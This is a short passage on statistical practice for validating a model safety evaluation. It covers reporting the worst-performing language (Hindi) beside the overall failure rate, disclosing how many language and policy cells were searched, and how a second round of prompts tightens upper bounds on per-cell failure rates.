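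*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends printing the worst group's result beside the average, here 5.0% for Hindi beside 2.0% overall. The second round makes this comparison fairer, because the highest rate in a first round is usually exaggerated. Bi and colleagues caution that a fresh sample doesn't remove every selection effect, since researchers may have picked the claim itself from many candidates. The report should therefore say that the developer looked at seven languages, 16 policy areas and 112 cells before singling out Hindi.

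The second round also adds 18 or 19 prompts to each Hindi cell, for a total of about 31. A Hindi cell with no failures in either round now has an upper bound of about 10% instead of 24%. If 8 of the 24 Hindi failures were about self-harm, the model would have failed about a quarter of the prompts in that cell, and the developer would know to examine self-harm prompts in Hindi next.
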